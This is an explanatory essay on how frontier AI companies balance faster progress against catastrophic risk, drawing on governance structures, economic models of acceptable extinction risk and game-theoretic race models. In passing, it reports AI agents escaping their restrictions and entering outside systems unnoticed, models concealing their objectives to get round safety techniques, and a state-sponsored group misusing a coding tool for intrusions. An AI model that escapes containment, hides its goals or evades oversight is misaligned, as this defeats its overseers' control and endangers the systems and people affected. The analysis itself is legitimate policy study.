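# How frontier AI companies weigh rapid progress against catastrophic risk, and what they owe the public

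## What is being weighed, and who decides?

A frontier AI company, often called a lab, trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. From time to time, each faces a decision roughly like this one. The company has a new model that is stronger than anything on sale, but its testers have found some evidence of danger. For example, the model is better than its predecessor at breaking into computer systems, and once or twice it has worked around the limits of its test environment. Nobody knows how serious that is, and the nearest rival is perhaps six months behind.

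The company can keep training, which would give it an even stronger model before it understands the current one. It can release the model to anyone who pays. It can limit access to vetted customers or block some kinds of requests. Or it can wait until its researchers know more.

Delaying a model's release reduces the danger but does not remove it, because companies use their own models long before customers do. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's further warning that a misbehaving model could introduce weaknesses into its systems or into the training of later models. OpenAI has already had similar trouble. The Ukrainian article *OpenAI adds a well-known opponent of AI to its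 board of directors* (Syzov, 2026) describes a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing.

### What speed would bring

The companies' case for moving fast relies heavily on medical benefits. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI's biggest humanitarian benefits to come from biomedicine, with more drug candidates, stronger effects and treatments for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) adds materials science, climate modelling and personalised teaching. Amodei also thinks economic growth could be extremely rapid if AI can do most mental work far better than people.

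There is also a defensive argument for releasing models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as OpenAI's head of global affairs, cites the idea of a "defenders window", a limited period in which hospitals, banks and power companies can use the best AI to repair their systems before attackers everywhere have equally strong tools. On this view, a company that withholds its model also withholds it from defenders.

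If these benefits are real, delay means more deaths, though how many depends on where the bottleneck is. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. If that time is fixed, a model that arrives six months late produces its cures six months late. If the agencies are already overloaded by then, as Amodei fears they will be without reform, the extra drug candidates would have spent those six months in a queue, so patients lose less from the delay. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI estimates the harm from a month of delay, and both sell the product whose potential benefits they describe.

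A company that delays loses customers and market position. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's stock-market filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. Such a loss would matter a great deal to shareholders but much less to the world, since most of the customers would buy from another company. If a rival will release a similar model in six months anyway, one company's restraint can delay the benefits and dangers by at most about six months.

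### What could go wrong

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm, from mass casualties to human extinction. Some documents attach a number to it, but the numbers differ.

Some of the harm would come from people who misuse a model. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a case from September 2025, one of several that Anthropic disclosed to investors. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets around the world, and had got into a small number of them. Amodei thinks that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than attacks on computers, because in biology the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender.

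A loss of control can cause harm that no human intends. An AI system pursues a goal that its makers did not mean to give it, and people can no longer stop or correct it. Nolan reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may reduce the company's ability to measure the problem. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

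Another danger is concentration of power. Amodei's example is an automated drone army that carries out an unlawful order which human soldiers might have refused. He has the same worry about companies, citing the East India Company as a precedent, and doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of the technology. A large lead in the race between companies gives a careful company time to test its model, but it also gives whoever controls that company more power over everyone else.

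Nobody has measured how likely any of this is. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026. Syzov quotes him as writing at the time that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. These are the personal judgements of well-informed people, so they are limited evidence. Stock-market filings are even weaker evidence, because companies list everything that might go wrong to protect themselves from lawsuits. Readers also disagree about the tone of Anthropic's filing. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger to sound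 like a normal company.

Some of these mistakes would be permanent, which affects how to weigh them. A company that waited too long can still release its model, but it cannot give back the lost time, and some patients cannot wait that long. If it released too early, it can switch off its own servers but cannot recall a stolen copy of the model or an engineered virus. Waiting is therefore valuable if it brings information. Three more months of tests give the company a chance to avoid a permanent mistake if they will show whether the danger is real, but otherwise it gives up three months of its lead for very little. Amodei mentions a difficulty that scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, which is that the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Some of the information a company would like to have before release becomes available only after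 release.

### Why the company's interest and the public's differ

An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people who had no part in making it. River pollution from a factory is a standard example. A frontier AI company creates both harms and benefits of this kind, and they can be enormous.

An example of the harmful kind, with invented figures, is a model release that would earn a company $10 billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the release is a bad bet for the world as a whole. But the company's shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If it is worth $1.5 trillion, about the valuation that investors expected for Anthropic in October 2026, their expected loss is only $1.5 billion, against $10 billion of earnings, and the release looks like a good bet to them.

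Insurance normally narrows such a gap, because insurers charge dangerous businesses more, which makes them bear some of the cost of the risk in advance. But in a passage that Nolan quotes, Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Victims would bear any losses that the company and its insurers could not pay. Executives and shareholders are not indifferent to extinction, since they would die too, but they are still a small group taking that risk on behalf of eight billion people.

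American securities law requires a company that sells shares to disclose the risks to investors, but it covers only harm that comes back to the company. Anthropic filled 93 of the 335 pages of its IPO filing with these risks, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, filled 38 of more than 250. Anthropic wrote, for instance, that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, and listed the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention and damage to its reputation and business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to the rest of the world, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

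Many of the benefits go to outsiders too. A patient who recovers gains far more than the drug's maker paid for the AI that helped to find it. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI ability had been falling about fortyfold a year, and when prices drop that fast, buyers keep much of the value. If the risk in the invented example stays the same, but the company earns only $1 billion from the release while other people gain $200 billion in better health and cheaper services, the world comes out about $101 billion ahead. But the company would not release the model, because its expected loss of $1.5 billion exceeds its earnings. A company that considers only its own gains and losses can therefore move too slowly as well as too fast. Which error is more likely depends on how large and how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody knows either.

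One legal response to the problem is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) quotes its charter, which names the benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit ...". In practice, the law may demand less of directors than the label suggests.

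### Who controls the companies

In late 2026 the five companies answer to very different bodies:

- OpenAI: a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.
- Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, can elect a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.
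- Google DeepMind: it is a division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.
- Meta: its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes through shares of the same kind.
- xAI: SpaceX bought it in 2026, and Elon Musk, who had 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its stock-market listing according to Avcioglu (2026), in *SpaceX IPO filing shows $4.3B quarterly loss, Musk’s grip on voting power*, still held voting control in December, as bdnews24 reported in *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026).

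No electorate or government appoints a majority on any of these boards, and ordinary shareholders have little say either. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 left the trust and the founders in place, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes the arrangement as a way to insulate the company from investor pressure. This insulation lets the company keep to a cautious decision when shareholders want more speed, but it would equally let the company keep to a reckless decision that shareholders oppose.

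Controlling a board also gives only indirect control over decisions about a particular model. According to Syzov, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board has the final say on the company's releases. Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will spot every capability it ought to restrict.

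The companies mostly follow their own rules when making those decisions. Several American states and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI, but Lehane conceded in September 2026 that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks". The remark is accurate, though Lehane had an interest in making it, since he was arguing for mandatory national standards that would also bind OpenAI's competitors. He also wrote that OpenAI will slow or stop work on a system that it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Until somebody else has the power to check, the public has to rely on OpenAI to judge which safeguards are sufficient.

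### Three separate questions

Arguments about these companies often run together three questions that need separate answers.

1. How much risk is it right to accept for faster progress? This depends on the size of the benefits, the odds of catastrophe and how much worse a permanent loss is than a late gain. A simple break-even formula can put those quantities side by side, though it cannot supply them.
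2. Who may decide? A company could judge the risk correctly and still have had no right to impose it on people who never agreed to it. An elected government would have a better claim to decide, and might decide badly.
3. Who shares the gains? A model that harms nobody could still enrich only its owners. Amodei fears an economy stuck on very fast growth and very high inequality, in which the difficulty is no longer to produce wealth but to let everyone have a part of it. No safety test has any bearing on that.

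## How much catastrophic risk is faster progress worth?

Economists and philosophers who try to answer this usually begin by treating advanced AI as a gamble. Let V0 be the value of the future without the technology, V1 its value with the technology if all goes well, and zero the value of extinction. If p is the probability of extinction, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × V1 on average. That beats V0 only if

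p < 1 − V0/V1

Suppose the future without AI is worth 100 units. If AI would raise that to 105, society should accept an extinction risk of at most 4.8%. At 125 the limit is 20%, at 200 it is 50%, and at 1,000 it is 90%.

Most of the disagreement is about V1. An economic forecast is not enough to estimate it, because people value extra money less the more they already have, so a world that is ten times richer is less than ten times better.

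### Why wealth alone justifies little risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He then works out how many years society should use it.

In Jones's example, using AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance that everyone dies. He values a year of American life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption. The expected loss is therefore 6% of consumption, which is less than the gain. But as people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. If the annual risk is 2% instead, the expected loss is 12% from the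 start, and society should not use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

How long society should keep using the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are, and society should use the AI for 40 years. That would make it 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk of extinction.

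The answers differ so much because wellbeing has an upper limit when γ is above 1. In Jones's calibration for γ = 2, a year of life at today's American consumption is worth 6 units. Doubling that consumption raises the value to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it to 7, only a sixth more than today.

Jones also considers a one-off gamble, to which the break-even rule applies directly. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With γ at 2, that future is worth 325 units under his assumptions. If AI raises growth to 10%, the future is worth 342, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/342, or about 5%. Infinite consumption from the first day raises the value only to 350 and the break-even risk to 7%. But if AI raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the future is worth 458 and the break-even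 risk rises to 29%.

The highest extinction risk worth accepting, in Jones's model:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives matter so much because they are the same kind of good that extinction destroys. An extra year of life counts as much as any other year, while extra consumption can add only so much to well-being.

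Jones prefers the lower rows of the table, where γ is higher. With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. He finds that unappealing, and much of economics assumes a higher γ. On the lower rows, wealth alone justifies a risk of a few percent at most. Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% is well above that, but below the limits if AI doubles the human lifespan. Anyone who accepts Amodei's estimate and still wants to go ahead must expect very large medical gains, or believe that stopping is impossible because somebody else would continue.

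A single risk limit for everyone also hides a conflict between rich and poor. Jones points out that people with very low incomes gain more from growth than rich people do and would rationally accept more risk.

### What is it worth paying to make AI safer?

The break-even rule treats the risk as fixed, but effort and money might reduce it. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and calculates how much society should spend on safety. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

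In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because the inputs are uncertain, he also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

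The main result is hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones uses. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 at that value. The model seems to include the safety benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

A more modest claim avoids this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. At $10 million a life, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by a little under a tenth of a percentage point, roughly from 1% to 0.9%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not name the right amount but that it was far more than anyone spends now.

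This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. A government can accept that conclusion without deciding what it owes to people who do not exist yet.

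### Going slowly in order to learn

Jones models a single gamble with an immediate outcome. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) instead studies a technology that spreads through the economy sector by sector. If the technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back to the old one.

Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. In one numerical example, a new technology starts with a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch to the technology when the extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it if it proves harmful. The sectors where it could do the least harm should therefore switch first.

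Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology, and that a disaster would cost between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. At 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60.

In their model, a better technology should spread more slowly, but only if the damage it could do would exceed its benefits. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, a short delay gives up less relative to the benefits still to come. If the potential damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

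In the model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since the sectors that could do the most harm to the public are not always the ones where the firms themselves would suffer.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that people learn at the same speed however few of them use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach society how to use it safely, or might add to the danger. Their growth rates are also far below the 10% in Jones's scenario. Because the model concerns adoption, it supports a cautious release, starting with low-risk uses, better than it supports a halt in training. It does not cover dangers that arise inside an AI company before any customer has the technology.

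### The deaths that delay would fail to prevent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that long delays are usually a mistake. He uses "superintelligence" to mean, roughly, AI far more capable than any human. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence that does what people want could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may die in a dangerous operation but will certainly die without it.

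Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are alive now. On average they have about 40 years left. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. The break-even rule gives 1 − 40/1,400, so a launch would raise average life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom does not recommend a 97% gamble. The calculation compares launching immediately with never launching, but the real choice also includes launching later.

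His next model therefore lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people continue to die of ordinary causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best delay for many combinations. With a starting risk of 20%:

- If the risk falls by 1% of its level each year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little.
- If it falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months.
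- If it falls by 50% a year, the best delay is 2.6 years.
- If it falls by 99% a year, the best delay is under ten months, because the work is finished so quickly.

The answers depend on what people value. In the 10% case, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3% a year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay drops to zero. If people also value each additional year less than the one before, it is about 1.1 years.

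Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In most of his scenarios, he assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after the system exists, then at 25% a year for another year. His advice depends heavily on these rates.

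A company can also use the wait to learn how dangerous its system is. When Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to launch on a fixed date. In one scenario, testing reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to three. The benefit disappears if the company has already decided to launch regardless of the results.

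### One year's delay, worked through

Suppose a superintelligence launched now would have a 20% chance of killing all eight billion people in the world, and a year of safety research would reduce that risk to 18%. To favour speed as much as possible, assume that a successful launch ends all ordinary deaths immediately, and ignore births.

If the company launches now, the expected number of deaths is 20% of eight billion, or 1.6 billion. If it waits, about 62 million people die during the year, at 170,000 a day. The launch then carries an 18% chance of killing the remaining 7.94 billion, which adds 1.43 billion expected deaths. The total is about 1.49 billion, so the delay saves roughly 110 million lives on average.

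If a year of research reduces the risk only to 19.8%, waiting instead leads to about 34 million more deaths. The two options break even at about 19.4%, so in this example a one-year delay is worthwhile if it removes more than about 3% of the existing risk.

Bostrom's own formula is less favourable to the same delay. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years but means nearly 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. At that rate, launching now and launching in a year are almost equally good. The rate is reasonable over several decades, because people alive today will grow old, but it makes short delays look worse than they are.

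### Do future people count?

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out everyone not yet born. Critics on LessWrong object that this assumption settles the answer in advance. One of them, Jan Kulveit, says the model also leaves out much of what living people want, since they care about their children's happiness and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replies that he does not endorse the narrow view as a complete ethics, and that it is useful to work out what each part of a larger view implies.

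Olle Häggström, another critic, is 58, so on Bostrom's account he has a personal stake in faster progress. But in *Full speed ahead*, he says he is more worried that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

When the choice is now or never, counting future people can favour either more caution or more risk. In Jones's model with γ at 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the highest acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

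Once delay is an option, future people have a strong interest in it. Launching ten years late takes away very little of a future that might last for millennia, while even a small reduction in extinction risk benefits them greatly. Bostrom himself made a version of this argument in 2003. Delay mostly harms people who would die during it. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. Company leaders who hope to live to see the benefits may therefore accept more risk than the public should, even if they are honest about the odds.

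Two other changes to the values would lower the acceptable risk. First, extinction may not be the worst outcome. In the example where AI raises the future from 100 units to 125, the limit falls from 20% to 11% if the bad outcome is permanent servitude, valued at minus 100, instead of extinction. Second, ordinary medical research, or AI much weaker than superintelligence, might also lengthen lives. That would raise V0, so less would be lost by waiting. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify much longer delays.

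### Does delay actually lower the risk?

Delaying an AI system makes it safer only if people use the extra time well. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. Computing power and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that capabilities jump when it ends. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would help more.

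Growing computing power is a particular problem for long pauses agreed between rivals. In the main case of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time needed to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years of full compliance.

Supporters of a halt think it is dangerous to wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities, so a plan to stop at the last safe moment may stop too late. It proposes a globally enforced halt and treats a 10% chance of extinction as sufficient reason for one. This position is defensible because it follows from Jones's limits if γ is 2 or more and AI does not greatly extend lifespans, and from the worked example if the years of delay produce useful research. It is much weaker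 if the halt also stops the research that would make a later launch safer.

A single company has less to gain from waiting than the world does, because rivals may use the time to overtake it. Amodei claims that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk. If that is true, waiting that long is much the better choice in the worked example, provided that the whole field slows down.

### Can probabilities this uncertain guide a decision?

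In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Someone unsure of the figure can still average different estimates. If they give equal weight to an expert who says 1% and another who says 25%, they should act as if the risk were 13%. But equal weighting requires a reason to trust both experts equally, and neither has a record of successful predictions about human extinction.

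The models themselves can also contain errors. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include the option of a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had kept it from finding the best choice, and that a pause was optimal in some of the cases. A decision-maker who relied on the original table would have received the wrong advice in those cases.

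Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reject the premise of these calculations in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly even when the technology improves quickly, which they think would give people time to notice failures and correct them. They consider a catastrophic loss of control speculative, and argue that estimates of its probability have no basis in either a record of similar events or an accepted theory, so they would not restrict AI based on them.

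They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit and repair many kinds of damage, for example with stronger computer security and better incident reporting. They also warn that confining powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those organisations' safeguards.

Their criticism works well against precise outputs, such as a best delay of 8.1 months or a budget of 15.8% of GDP, but less well against the limits themselves. A limit of 5% sets how confident people must be that AI is safe before they go ahead, and the lack of a reliable estimate does not give them that confidence.

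Slow adoption is also less reassuring when the danger begins inside AI companies. Hospitals and banks may take decades to reorganise around AI, but Anthropic already uses its models to write much of its code, and OpenAI's agents got into outside computer systems without its researchers knowing. Resilience can keep a bad accident from becoming a catastrophe, and is worth funding even if the risk of extinction is zero. But it takes years to build, so people who favour it also have a reason to want some delay.

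## Why might competition push a company past the risk it would choose alone?

A company with no rivals could wait as long as its own estimate of the danger justified. When a rival is close behind, it may lose its lead by waiting. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Game theory can explain how companies end up moving fast even when all of them would prefer to go slowly.

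### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

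A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B 0.6, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. Without a rival, A would choose complete safety. With a rival, that choice gives A a score of −0.1, which B can beat with any safety level below 0.7. Winning that way is worth almost 0.7 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.5, so B cuts its precautions and A has to cut its own in response.

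This goes on until A's safety is down to 0.6. A's victory is then worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, and B could win only with a safety level below 0.3, which would be worth no more to it than letting A win. So A wins, but with a 40% chance of disaster. Both teams would have done better if A had won with complete safety, because A would have had 1 instead of 0.6, and B 0.5 instead of 0.3. But A cannot choose that outcome, because B would cut its own safety and win.

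The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5 and A's lead were 0.1, A's safety would be 0.2 and the chance of disaster 80%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, A would be completely safe.

### More teams, more hostility, more information

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random and work out the average risk. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 1:

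| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In this model, risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know how capable any team is, including their own. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, teams without this information choose complete safety. Information can't make them any safer, but a team that learns its lead is narrow will cut its precautions.

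The percentages are not forecasts. They are high partly because a team in this example can make up for any lack of skill by dropping its precautions. When skill matters more, a team gains less by cutting corners, and the risk falls. Extra teams can then reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

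### What later models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work.) In the model, more firms means more risk. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

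Companies can do better if they can observe and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of that research. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, the leader pauses to let safety research catch up, because a disaster would end its own profits too. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can settle into either pattern.

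This model also qualifies the 2013 finding about information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so they can react to a close rival only by cutting precautions. Firms that compete repeatedly can use the same information to check that a rival is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm could build a large lead before its rival noticed. But transparency does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, faster detection can tempt each firm to let the other stop first. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until a disaster occurs.

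Competition can also delay a launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experience.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised the player's chance of a setback at the end. Players' behaviour did not differ significantly between a maximum setback risk of 60% and one of 90%. They chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind, though these two findings come from analyses that were not planned in advance. Because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk,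 the experiment is better evidence of how people react to a rival than of how they would treat a catastrophe that everyone shares.

Gan (2026) estimates the size of this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. Gan attributes about 65% of the extra risk to the contest for first place, and the rest to each lab bearing only part of the danger it creates.

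The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed. The result shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, not that the race will happen. The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, at least until the labs have far more computing power. According to the model's formula, a 69-month path means cutting that research from half of a lab's computing power to less than 0.1%.

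### The argument from less careful rivals

Companies that warn about the danger and build AI anyway usually say that things would be worse without them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building the technology gives up its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when many developers can build powerful AI, the risk depends heavily on how they train it, what safeguards they use and whether they are willing to hold it back.

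An example with invented figures shows when a careful company reduces risk by competing. Its AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival's would carry 20%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes and wins half the time, the average risk is 15%. But if its entry makes both companies hurry and raises both risks by a third, the average is 20%, the same as if it had stayed out.

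Even without that complication, the argument holds only if others would build the technology anyway, being ahead gives the careful company influence, and the company eventually uses its lead to work on safety.

### How far behind are the rivals?

The leading companies' models have similar test scores. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 53 each.

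Kimi is also an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters. Researchers have measured how far such models trail the best closed ones:

- On Epoch AI's combined index of ability, the average gap since January 2026 has been four months.
- The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, stood at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, as Head Topics' *Open-Source AI Led by Chinese Companies*, a Japanese article, reports.
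- Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared how long a task the models can complete and estimated a gap of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- For breaking into computer systems, Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months in August, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven.

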